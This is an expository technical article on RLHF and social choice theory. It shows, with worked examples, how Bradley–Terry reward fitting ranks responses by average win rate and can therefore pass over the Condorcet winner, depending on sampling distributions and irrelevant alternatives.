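# Why RLHF with a single reward can miss the Condorcet winner

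## Comparisons, rewards and majority winners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical model converts many such choices into a reward, a single number for each response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, since people can often tell which of two answers they prefer without being able to say exactly why.

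People also disagree about answers, and fitting a reward resolves their disagreements much as an election turns conflicting preferences into one ordering. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has had a standard for such procedures since the eighteenth century. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others in one-on-one comparisons, that option should win. Theorists call it the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. RLHF can miss it because the reward fitted to the labelers' comparisons sometimes ranks another response higher. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, and then no set of rewards can reproduce them.

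### How RLHF turns comparisons into a trained model

RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. He describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people can differ on these, so the way RLHF handles disagreement matters in practice.

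The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, an existing language model, on answers that people had written, and used the result as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning terms, a policy here is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses, written π(y) for a response y to some fixed prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training.

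Next, a model generates several candidate responses to each prompt. The distribution they are drawn from is the sampling distribution, μ. For InstructGPT, most candidates came from the fine-tuned models and some from models further along in training, so μ was close but not identical to the reference policy.

Labelers, the people who judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, then compare the candidates. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, asked them to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The developers considered this high given the difficulty of the task, but two labelers still disagreed on roughly one comparison in four.

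The comparisons go into a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. That number is the scalar reward r(y). To connect rewards with choices, RLHF normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of labelers who prefer y to y′, written p(y, y′), depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

p(y, y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

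The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(y) − r(y′). When the rewards are equal, a labeler has a 50% chance of choosing y. The chance rises to about 73% when y's reward is higher by 1, and to about 88% when it is higher by 2. Equivalently, the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will choose y. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo documented the formula in 1928, and Bradley and Terry, for whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

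Fitting the reward model means choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable under this formula. Only differences between rewards affect the fit, so adding 10 to every reward does not change it. The InstructGPT developers shifted the scale so that the answers their labelers had written averaged a reward of zero.

The formula has one reward for all labelers. A win rate of 60% could arise because every labeler chooses y six times in ten, or because 60% of labelers always choose y and the other 40% never do. The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish these two populations. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work connecting RLHF with voting theory, note that standard methods treat conflicting labels as noisy observations of a common truth. They argue that when labelers hold different views, fitting a reward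 is a form of preference aggregation, and the choice of method determines whose preferences prevail. The rest of this discussion takes win rates in the second sense, as shares of a population with stable but differing opinions.

The last step trains the policy. In its standard form the training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom produced. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often. A policy that always gives the same one of them has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, and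 pays a penalty of 1.1τ.

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. A policy trained on reward alone can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book). The KL coefficient τ sets the weight of the penalty. The InstructGPT developers write this coefficient as β, while Halpern and colleagues write it as 1/β, so a large β means a heavy penalty in the InstructGPT paper and a light one in Halpern's. With a large τ, the trained policy stays near the reference policy. As τ goes to zero, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

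### Five labelers and three responses

In the running example, five labelers rank three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. Two labelers rank A over B over C, and the other three rank C over A over B. For instance, C could be a short answer, A a long one, and B the same long answer with a careless mistake in it. All five labelers prefer A to B, but three like the short answer best and the other two like it least.

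The collection of all the labelers' rankings or comparisons for one prompt is a preference profile. What RLHF uses of it is the pairwise win rate p(y, y′) for each pair, and these follow from counting:

- A against B: all five labelers rank A higher, so p(A, B) is 100%.
- C against A: the three labelers who put C first prefer it to A, so p(C, A) is 60%.
- C against B: the same three labelers prefer C to B, so p(C, B) is 60%.

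The table gives the share of labelers who prefer the response in the row to the response in the column.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 100% | 40% |
| **B** | 0% | – | 40% |
| **C** | 60% | 60% | – |

These labelers disagree somewhat more than OpenAI's did. Across every pair of labelers and every pair of responses, they agree in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%.

Two papers used in the later analysis include the same profile with different labels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) includes it as Example 3.10, with responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ in place of A, B and C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a story about favorite colors, with red for A, green for B and blue for C.

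### Winners, cycles and averages

A Condorcet winner is a response that more than half the labelers prefer in each one-on-one comparison with another response. In the example it is C, which beats both A and B by 60–40. A profile can have at most one, since two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other.

C also meets a stronger condition than being the Condorcet winner, because three of the five labelers rank it first. A Condorcet winner doesn't need a majority of first choices. Suppose two of five labelers rank X over Y over Z, two rank Z over Y over X, and one ranks Y over X over Z. Only one labeler ranks Y first, yet Y beats both X and Z by three votes to two. Someone who doubts that a compromise like Y should win might reject the Condorcet standard in this case and still be uneasy about a method that passes over C.

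Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If one labeler ranks X over Y over Z, another ranks Y over Z over X, and a third ranks Z over X over Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each labeler's ranking is consistent, and this circle, called a Condorcet cycle, arises only when their votes are combined. If no votes are tied, a profile without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. But a profile with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three beat one another in a circle by narrow margins and the fourth beats all three.

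Majority contests ignore the size of a victory. The average win rate, or Borda score, accounts for it by averaging a response's pairwise win rates over its opponents. A wins 100% of the votes against B and 40% against C, for an average of 70%. C wins 60% against each opponent, so it averages 60%. Voting theorists usually compute the same quantity from ballots. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives a version for three options in which a voter's first choice earns two points, the second earns one and the last earns none. A collects seven of a possible ten points, which is the same 70%.

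The ballot count gives every opponent equal weight. In RLHF, the weights come from the sampling distribution μ, because a response that μ produces often is the opponent in more comparisons. The five-labeler example uses equal weights unless stated otherwise.

The average win rate is also named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. The two men disagreed about who should win an election, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, their argument began a debate in which both sides have good arguments. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. A rule that holds a vote between every pair of responses and picks the response that wins all its votes is Condorcet consistent by construction, whatever it does when no such response exists. Choosing the response with the most first places is not Condorcet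 consistent. In the profile with X, Y and Z, it would return a tie between X and Z and leave out Y, which beats them both.

### Whether a suitable reward exists, and whether fitting finds it

For a reward to order the responses as majorities do, Liu, Long and colleagues require that r(y) be greater than r(y′) whenever more than half the labelers prefer y to y′. This condition doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula or on the size of the majorities. For the five labelers in the table, a reward of 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B meets the condition. No reward can meet it when there is a Condorcet cycle, because the rewards would have to decrease at each step and still return to the starting value.

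Bradley–Terry fitting gives the Condorcet winner the highest reward if the labelers' win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, there are enough comparisons, and the reward model is flexible enough. Under the formula, a majority prefers one response to another exactly when the first has the higher reward.

The five labelers' win rates do not follow the formula. C beats A 60–40, which requires r(C) to exceed r(A) by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. C also beats B 60–40, so r(C) must exceed r(B) by the same amount. That would make r(A) and r(B) equal and predict an even split between A and B, but all five labelers prefer A. No rewards match all three win rates, so fitting compromises among them. The fitted rewards put A first, even though the model could have given C the highest reward.

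## How Bradley–Terry fitting turns win rates into rewards

The fitted rewards put A first because they reproduce each response's total number of wins, though not the win rate for each pair. If labelers compare every pair equally often, matching the totals ranks the responses by average win rate, and A's average is higher than C's.

### Matching predicted wins to observed wins

Take one prompt and give each response its own reward, free to take any value. Let n(y, y′) be the number of times labelers compare y with y′, and let σ stand for the logistic function. Assume there are enough comparisons that y wins a share p(y, y′) of them, with no sampling error. The log-likelihood of a set of rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to all the labelers' choices together:

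L(r) = Σ n(y, y′) · [p(y, y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + p(y′, y) · log σ(r(y′) − r(y))]

The sum has one term for each pair of responses. At the rewards that make L as large as possible, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so for a single pair the derivative with respect to r(y) is n(y, y′) times

p(y, y′) · (1 − σ(r(y) − r(y′))) − p(y′, y) · σ(r(y) − r(y′))

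Since p(y, y′) and p(y′, y) sum to 1, this simplifies to p(y, y′) − σ(r(y) − r(y′)), the observed win rate minus the predicted one. Adding up over y's opponents and setting the total to zero gives the stationarity condition:

Σ n(y, y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ n(y, y′) · p(y, y′)

Both sums run over the other responses y′, and every response y has its own equation. The left side is the expected number of comparisons y wins under the fitted rewards, and the right side is the number it did win. L is concave because log σ is, so any rewards that satisfy all the equations maximize L. These rewards are unique up to a constant added to all of them, provided that a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses.

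The condition constrains each response's total wins, but not its win rate against each opponent. The rewards can predict ten wins too few for y against one opponent if they predict ten too many against another. Hunter's 2004 paper on fitting the Bradley–Terry model writes the log-likelihood L so that each response's total wins multiply the logarithm of its strength. The fit therefore depends on the data only through each response's total wins and the number of times each pair met.

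### The five labelers' rewards

Suppose each of the five labelers compares every pair once. A's win rates add up to 140% (100% against B and 40% against C), C's add up to 120%, and B's add up to 40%. The predicted win rates for each of the three must add up to the same total as the observed ones.

That leaves one unknown. Let x be the amount by which the prediction for A against B falls short of 100%. To keep A's sum at 140%, the prediction for A against C must be too high by x. The prediction for C against A is then too low by x, so the one for C against B must be too high by x. The predicted win rates are 1 − x for A over B, 0.4 + x for A over C and 0.6 + x for C over B. Since r(A) − r(B) has to equal r(A) − r(C) plus r(C) − r(B), the log odds must add up in the same way:

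log((1 − x) / x) = log((0.4 + x) / (0.6 − x)) + log((0.6 + x) / (0.4 − x))

The solution is x ≈ 0.176. With r(B) set to 0, r(C) is about 1.24 and r(A) about 1.55.

| | Share of labelers | Predicted from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 100% | 82.4% |
| **A over C** | 40% | 57.6% |
| **C over B** | 60% | 77.6% |

All three predictions are off by the same 17.6 points, and the prediction for A against C is on the wrong side of 50%. More comparisons would not correct these errors, because the calculation already uses exact population shares.

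A different group of five labelers can produce the same rewards. Suppose three rank A over C over B, one ranks C over A over B, and one ranks B over C over A. A beats B by four votes to one, A beats C by three to two, and C beats B by four to one. The win rates for A, C and B again sum to 140%, 120% and 40%, so the rewards are again 1.55, 1.24 and 0. The Condorcet winner is A in this group but C in the first, and the rewards can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

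Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove a related property, which they call monotonicity, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). If labelers choose one response over another a few more times, the chosen response's reward rises relative to that of every other response, including those not in the new comparisons. This is usually desirable. In the example, each additional vote for A over B also raises A's reward relative to C's.

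### Why the rewards follow the average win rate

The ranking by average win rate holds for any number of responses and any win rates, as long as the pairs come from independent draws. Suppose that for each comparison the developers draw two responses independently from the sampling distribution μ. Over many comparisons, n(y, y′) is then proportional to μ(y) · μ(y′). Every term in the stationarity condition for y contains the factor μ(y), which cancels and leaves

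Σ μ(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ μ(y′) · p(y, y′)

It helps to include y itself among its opponents. A response has an even chance against itself, both in the formula, where σ(0) = 1/2, and by convention in the data, where p(y, y) = 1/2. Including it adds the same amount, μ(y)/2, to both sides. The right side is now the average win rate of y against an opponent drawn from μ. Call it W(y). For the left side, define a function of a number x:

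G(x) = Σ μ(y′) · σ(x − r(y′))

G(x) is the predicted average win rate of a response with reward x, and G is the same function for every response. The stationarity condition becomes G(r(y)) = W(y) for every y. G is increasing because σ is, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher W.

That last step uses only the fact that the logistic function is increasing. But the stationarity condition depends on the logistic form, so the result may not hold for other models of choice. The argument does not require labelers' preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

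In the five-labeler example with equal sampling, W is 63.3% for A, 56.7% for C and 30% for B. These values are closer to 50% than the averages over opponents alone (70%, 60% and 20%) because W includes a third, imaginary contest that each response half wins. This extra contest can change the order of the responses only when sampling is unequal. When it does, the rewards follow the order of W.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the theorem for reward learning from people who disagree. They assume that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up and argue by contradiction: if the response with the higher average win rate had the lower reward, the two responses' stationarity equations could not both hold. They study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the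 reward model, such as who the labeler is. The theorem shows that fitting combines these contexts by Borda's rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar findings. A similar result holds for tournaments, the setting for which Zermelo devised the formula. When all players meet equally often, the fitted ratings rank them by number of wins. Theorists now use the result to describe RLHF. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat RLHF without regularization as a rule that returns the response with the highest Borda score, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the result to conclude that RLHF would select A from the five-labeler profile. The description is accurate under the conditions of the theorem. The easiest condition to overlook is the equal or independent sampling of pairs.

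*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) covers independent draws from an unequal μ. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and notes that similar conclusions apply to RLHF. One example has two equally common types of labeler and three responses. The first response beats the third with 57.5% of the votes, the second beats the third with 52.0%, and the second beats the first with 50.2%. When μ produces the third response 2% of the time and the other two equally often, the second response ranks highest. When the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response ranks highest, although the second still beats both of the others. The labelers' preferences are the same in both cases, and the effect persists with unlimited data.

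They find the same sensitivity using a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the five possible answers as the responses, estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and computed average win rates from those rewards. With equal sampling, "not too likely" ranked first, but a moderate change in the sampling distribution put a different answer first. The win rates come from a model of the survey answers because Pew did not ask anyone to compare the options in pairs.

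### Fitting a false model as a projection

The stationarity condition describes the fitted rewards one response at a time. Considered one pair at a time, the fit is the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to the labelers' win rates. Statisticians, including Bühlmann and Huber (1963), had long studied which sets of win rates the formula can represent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what fitting returns when the formula cannot represent the win rates.

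Their answer comes from splitting the negative log-likelihood into two parts. One part measures how divided the labelers are on each pair, which no choice of rewards can affect. The other is a KL divergence for each pair, between the observed win rate p and the predicted win rate q:

p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate. Fitting minimizes its average over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compare it. Pukdee and colleagues describe the result as a KL projection of the true win rates onto the Bradley–Terry family. (The KL penalty in the policy step is separate and compares two policies rather than two win rates.) If the formula can represent the true win rates, the smallest possible average is zero and the fit recovers those win rates on every pair that appears in the data.

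For the five labelers, the fitted rewards have a divergence of 0.193 on A against B, 0.062 on A against C and 0.077 on C against B, for an average of 0.111. Rewards of 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B order the responses as the majorities do, but their average divergence is 0.202. Most of the difference comes from C against B, where a reward gap of 2 predicts an 88% win rate and the labelers prefer C only 60% of the time. Among rewards that don't put A above C, the best fit is a tie between the two at about 1.39, with an average divergence of 0.116. The fit therefore ranks A above C, the Condorcet winner, because doing so lowers the average divergence from 0.116 to 0.111. Likelihood measures how accurate the predicted percentages are and adds no special penalty for a prediction on the wrong side of 50%.

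Pukdee and colleagues also test the projection on synthetic data. They start with win rates that follow the formula exactly, then alter them so that they no longer do, while keeping the closest set of rewards the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards fitted to the altered data and to the original data are about equally close to that set. The predicted win rates are off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data and 2.8 for the original. Both errors were still shrinking at the largest sample size, so the experiment does not show exactly where they would level off, but in theory the error for the altered data cannot reach zero.

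The rewards can settle down as comparisons accumulate even if the reward model hasn't captured people's preferences, because the fit is only approaching the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true win rates. Comparing predicted with observed win rates on individual pairs is a more useful check, although it requires several labelers per pair.

### When no finite fit exists

The likelihood sometimes has no maximum. If labelers compare only A and B and all of them choose A, the log-likelihood is proportional to log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which keeps rising as the gap between the rewards grows. The same happens whenever a response has never lost a comparison.

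Suppose we draw an arrow from y to y′ if at least one labeler has chosen y over y′. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in general, a finite maximum exists exactly when, within each set of responses linked by comparisons, the arrows lead from any response to any other. Hunter attributes the condition to Ford (1957), who expressed it as a partition. If the responses split into two groups and no member of the second has ever beaten a member of the first, there is no finite fit. The five labelers' data meet this condition even though A beats B unanimously, because two labelers prefer B to C and three prefer C to A, which gives a path from B back to A.

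If only one person ranks the candidates for a prompt, as can easily happen when labels are expensive, the top response has no losses. Fitting rewards to that ranking alone then gives no finite optimum, so something else has to keep the rewards finite.

In their theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² from the log-likelihood, where λ is a small positive number. The penalized problem always has exactly one solution. Its rewards average zero, so adding a constant to all of them no longer gives another solution. If no comparisons link two sets of responses, the rewards in each set average zero separately, and they rank responses across the two sets even though no labeler compared them.

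When the evidence is one-sided, the penalty determines how large the reward gaps are. In the example with only A and B, where their comparison has a total weight of 1, λ = 0.1 produces a gap of 2.13 and a predicted win rate of 89% for A. With the same labeler choices, λ = 0.01 produces a gap of 3.91 and a predicted win rate of 98%.

The ordering theorem still holds with the penalty if labelers compare all pairs equally often. The penalty adds a term λ · r(y) to the predicted side of the stationarity condition. This term increases with the reward and has the same form for every response, so the same proof works. The proof fails when μ is unequal, because canceling the factor μ(y) turns the new term into (λ/μ(y)) · r(y). The penalty then shrinks rewards toward zero more strongly for responses that μ seldom produces, so a rare response with a high average win rate can get a lower reward than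 a common one with a lower win rate.

### Unequal pair counts and shared parameters

The proof also fails if pair counts do not come from independent draws. The factor μ(y) cancels only because n(y, y′) is a product of two numbers, one for each response. With arbitrary counts, each response is compared with its own mix of opponents, and a response can accumulate wins because it is often paired with weak ones.

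In a dataset from Noothigattu and colleagues, labelers choose response D over E in 6 of 10 comparisons and E over F in 100 of 101, and never compare D with F. E wins 94% of its comparisons (104 of 111) and D wins 60%, yet the fitted reward of D is higher than that of E by log(6/4), or about 0.41. The fit matches each response's total wins, and D's only opponent is E, so the fit must match D's win rate against E. It reproduces both observed pairwise win rates exactly. Ranking the responses by overall win rate is misleading here because most of E's wins are against F. Noothigattu and colleagues constructed the dataset for another purpose, to show that pooling two datasets can reverse the order of a pair even when the separate fits agree on it.

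Whether real comparisons meet the condition depends on how developers collect them. When labelers rank a fixed set of candidates, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, each full ranking compares every pair once, so the counts within the set are equal. If each comparison instead pairs an answer from a new model with one from an older model, the counts are generally not products, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the order.

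The other idealization is that each response's reward can be set independently. Reward models are neural networks, so changing the parameters to raise one response's reward usually changes others too. When rewards can be set independently and each labeler has a consistent ranking, a response y that everyone prefers to z always receives a higher reward than z. This is because y does at least as well as z against every other response, so its average win rate is higher. In the example, this guarantees that A receives a higher reward than B.

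That guarantee can fail when the reward model is restricted, as a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows. The reward there is a linear function of features that the six candidates share, and all simulated voters agree on which of two particular candidates is better. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted both this unanimous preference and the majority ranking in all thirty runs. The failures became more frequent as the number of comparisons grew, so noise was not the cause. The preferences were built to produce this outcome, and a large neural network is far more flexible than a linear function of a few features, so the simulation does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

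## How the response that beats every other can receive a lower reward

RLHF can miss the Condorcet winner even when the fitting works as intended. With equal sampling, unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set independently for each response, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy always gives the top-ranked response. For the five labelers, that is A, although C is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues use these labelers' preferences to prove that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent.

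### Majorities and averages

C is the Condorcet winner because its win rates against A and B are both above 50%. It would still be the Condorcet winner if those rates were 51% or 99%, but the average win rate changes with every vote.

A wins 100% of the votes against B and C wins 60%, which puts A 40 points ahead. Against each other, A wins 40% and C wins 60%, which cuts A's lead by 20 points. A is therefore 20 points ahead in total, or 10 points ahead on average. Its large win over B, which nobody ranks first, outweighs its narrow loss to C.

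A's higher reward depends on where its supporters rank B. Suppose the two labelers who rank A over B over C switch to B over A over C. No labeler has changed their preference between C and either other response, so C still beats both by 60–40. A still beats B, but by 60–40 instead of unanimously. A's average falls from 70% to 50% while C's stays at 60%, so C now gets the highest reward.

The average also depends on how consistently labelers choose. In Shirali and colleagues' example, the second of three responses beats both of the others, but with equal sampling the first response has the higher average, 53.6% to 51.1%. They then halve every difference in reward before it enters the logistic function, which makes each labeler's choices more random without changing what any labeler likes best. The second response still beats both of the others, and now it also has the highest average, 53.4%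 to 52.0%.

Halpern and colleagues describe the average win rate as a measure of how broadly acceptable a response is. It favors compromises over responses that divide people, and critics of Borda's rule object that it can therefore favor bland options over distinctive ones. Three of the five labelers rank C first and two rank it last, while nobody ranks A last. The majority's preference for C doesn't settle whether A's broader acceptability makes it the better answer.

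### How low the Condorcet winner can rank

The Condorcet winner can't have the lowest reward. Every vote for one response is a vote against another, so the responses' average win rates have a mean of 50%. The Condorcet winner wins more than half the votes against each opponent, so its average is above 50%, and some other response's average must be below 50%.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) expresses the same quantity in votes. For each response, it subtracts the votes against from the votes for in every contest and adds up the results. With the five labelers' votes, A scores +4, C scores +2 and B scores −6. The scores always sum to zero, and a Condorcet winner's score is positive because the winner gets more votes for than against in every contest.

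The limit also holds when responses are sampled unequally. If the developers draw both responses in each pair independently from μ, the mean of W weighted by μ is still 50%, and the Condorcet winner's W is still above it.

It can still come second from last. Suppose 100 labelers rank ten responses. 52 of them rank C first, and the other 48 rank it last. All 100 agree that one of the remaining nine responses is worse than the other eight, and they split evenly on every pair among those eight. The average win rates are then:

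- C beats all nine opponents by 52–48, for an average of 52%.
- Each of the eight wins 100% of the votes against the weak response, 48% against C, and 50% against each of the other seven, for an average of 55.3%.
- The weak response wins 48% against C and nothing against the rest, for an average of 5.3%.

C beats every other response, but its fitted reward ranks ninth out of ten. If the weak response has a reward of 0, C has a reward of about 2.76 and the other eight each have about 2.89. The gap is small, but without a KL penalty the trained policy never produces C.

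The five-labeler profile is the same construction with only three responses, where B is the weak response and A is the only one in the middle group. With n responses, C comes second from last whenever the share of labelers who rank it first is above 1/2 but below 1/2 + 1/(2n). The upper limit is about 67% for three responses and 55% for ten. A Condorcet winner is therefore most at risk of receiving a lower reward than another response when its majority is narrow.

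Some voting rules rely on the fact that the Condorcet winner never has the lowest average. Baldwin's rule, one of those that Goto and Nakada analyze, removes the response with the lowest average, recomputes the averages among the remaining responses, and repeats, so it never removes the Condorcet winner. With the five labelers, it would remove B first and then choose C over A. Ordinary reward fitting uses the averages only once, with all responses included.

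### How many first places guarantee the highest reward

Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that RLHF also fails majority consistency, a weaker condition than Condorcet consistency. Majority consistency requires a method to select any response that a majority of labelers rank first. Three of the five labelers rank C first, but RLHF does not select it. RLHF would have selected C if a larger majority had ranked it first, and the size needed depends on the number of responses.

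Suppose a share q of labelers rank C first, and the rest may rank it anywhere. C wins at least q of the votes against each of its n − 1 opponents, so its win rates add up to at least q(n − 1). A rival, A, can win at most 1 − q of the votes against C. Against the other n − 2 responses it can win all the votes, for a total of at most (1 − q) + (n − 2). C is certain to have the higher reward only if

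q(n − 1) > (1 − q) + (n − 2)

which simplifies to q > (n − 1)/n. This bound is exact. If everyone who ranks C first ranks A second, and everyone else ranks A first and C last, then A has the higher reward whenever q is below (n − 1)/n, and the two tie when q equals it.

With two responses, a simple majority of labelers must rank a response first to guarantee it the highest reward. With three, the requirement is two thirds, which is why 60% was not enough for C. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and over that range the requirement rises from 75% to about 89%. If 85% of labelers rank C first among nine responses and the other 15% rank it last, C's average is 85%, but A's can reach 89%.

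These worst cases require that every labeler who doesn't rank C first ranks it last, and that all labelers prefer A to every response other than C. In less extreme cases, C can have the highest reward even when far fewer labelers rank it first. The bound only means that the number of labelers who rank a response first is not enough to determine whether RLHF will select it, unless nearly all of them do.

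### Adding a response that nobody wants

If the five labelers choose only between A and C, C wins 60–40 and gets the higher reward. Adding B to the comparison gives A a higher reward than C, even though B loses to both and no labeler has changed their mind about A and C.

This violates a principle that social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its usual form, it requires the order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two against each other, not on how they rank a third option or whether that option is present. Under Bradley–Terry fitting, both can change the order. Adding B moves A ahead of C, and with B already present, A's supporters can move C ahead of A by raising B in their own rankings, as in the earlier variation.

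Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the effect of adding a response by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colors and one member of a simulated population with the five labelers' preferences. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train Gemma with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When the only colors were red and blue (A and C), the trained model almost never answered red. When the comparisons also included green (B), it answered red almost every time. The experiment used one prompt and one-word answers, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but it shows that the reversal can occur with a finite dataset and a neural reward model.

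A Condorcet winner can lose its status when a new response is added only if at least half the labelers do not prefer it to the new response. Adding B can't make C lose its status, because C beats B. Removing other responses can't either, since a Condorcet winner still beats all those that remain.

Violating independence doesn't by itself discredit a ranking method. Arrow's impossibility theorem (1950) shows that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy independence for every preference profile if it also respects unanimous preferences and doesn't copy one person's ranking. But the failure is avoidable for the five labelers. Their majorities contain no cycle, so ranking the responses by majority vote gives C, A, B, and the order of any two responses depends only on the votes between them.

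The same weakness affects leaderboards that rank AI models by human preference. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) measures how far a model can rise under the Borda count through strategic nomination, in which someone enters extra candidates to raise the model's position. As an alternative, it considers a count that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Applied to the five labelers' rankings, this count puts C ahead of A by 3.67 points to 3.5, and C also leads when B is absent. However, no rule that gives fixed points for each rank is Condorcet consistent, so this count will miss the Condorcet winner for some other sets of rankings.

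### How often B has to appear

B's influence depends on how often the sampling distribution μ produces it. The rewards follow W, which counts a response's contest against itself as half a win, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also does. A's advantage over C is the sum of its advantages against each possible opponent, weighted by how often that opponent appears:

W(A) − W(C) = μ(B) · (1 − 0.6) + μ(A) · (0.5 − 0.6) + μ(C) · (0.4 − 0.5)

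The last two terms add up to −0.1 · (μ(A) + μ(C)). Since μ(A) + μ(C) = 1 − μ(B), the whole expression simplifies to 0.5 · μ(B) − 0.1. A therefore gets a higher reward than C exactly when B makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, regardless of how the rest are split between A and C.

If B is the long answer with the careless mistake, then which answer gets the highest reward depends on how often the sampled model makes that mistake, even though everyone agrees that it makes the answer worse. The short answer (C) gets the highest reward if the mistake appears in 15% of the samples, and the correct long answer (A) does if it appears in 25%. A developer who collected new comparisons from an improved model that made the mistake less often could reverse the result without any labeler changing their mind.

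The same calculation works for any three responses in which C narrowly beats A and A does better than C against B. Let m be the amount by which C's win rate against A exceeds one half, and let d be A's win rate against B minus C's. Then A gets the higher reward when

μ(B) > m / (m + d)

For the five labelers, m is 0.1 and d is 0.4. In the example where Shirali and colleagues raised the third response's share from 2% to 4%, m is 0.0021 and d is 0.0545, so the reversal happens at a share of 3.7%.

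In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of labeler disagree strongly about two responses, and the second response beats the first with 50.2% of the votes. They then add a third response that is neither type's favorite. The first response beats it with 86% of the votes and the second beats it with 63%. With equal sampling, W is 62% for the first response and 55% for the second. By the formula, the third response would only have to make up about 1% of the samples to put the first response ahead. When a majority is that narrow, almost any weak response that loses more heavily to the runner-up than to the winner can give the runner-up the higher reward.

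Shirali and colleagues tested how often the sampling distribution matters outside constructed examples by repeating their model-based analysis of the electric vehicle question on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. A change from equal sampling could alter the ranking by average win rate for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. They measured the size of a change by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move from some answers to others. In half the cases, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough to alter the ranking. In the five-labeler example, a distance of only 0.13 is enough, since B's share has to fall from a third to a fifth.

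How often each answer is sampled doesn't affect which answer a majority prefers in any pair, so changing the sampling can't change the Condorcet winner. For each of those 136 questions, under at least one of the two sampling distributions, the highest reward must go to an answer that is not the Condorcet winner.

### Paraphrases of the same answer

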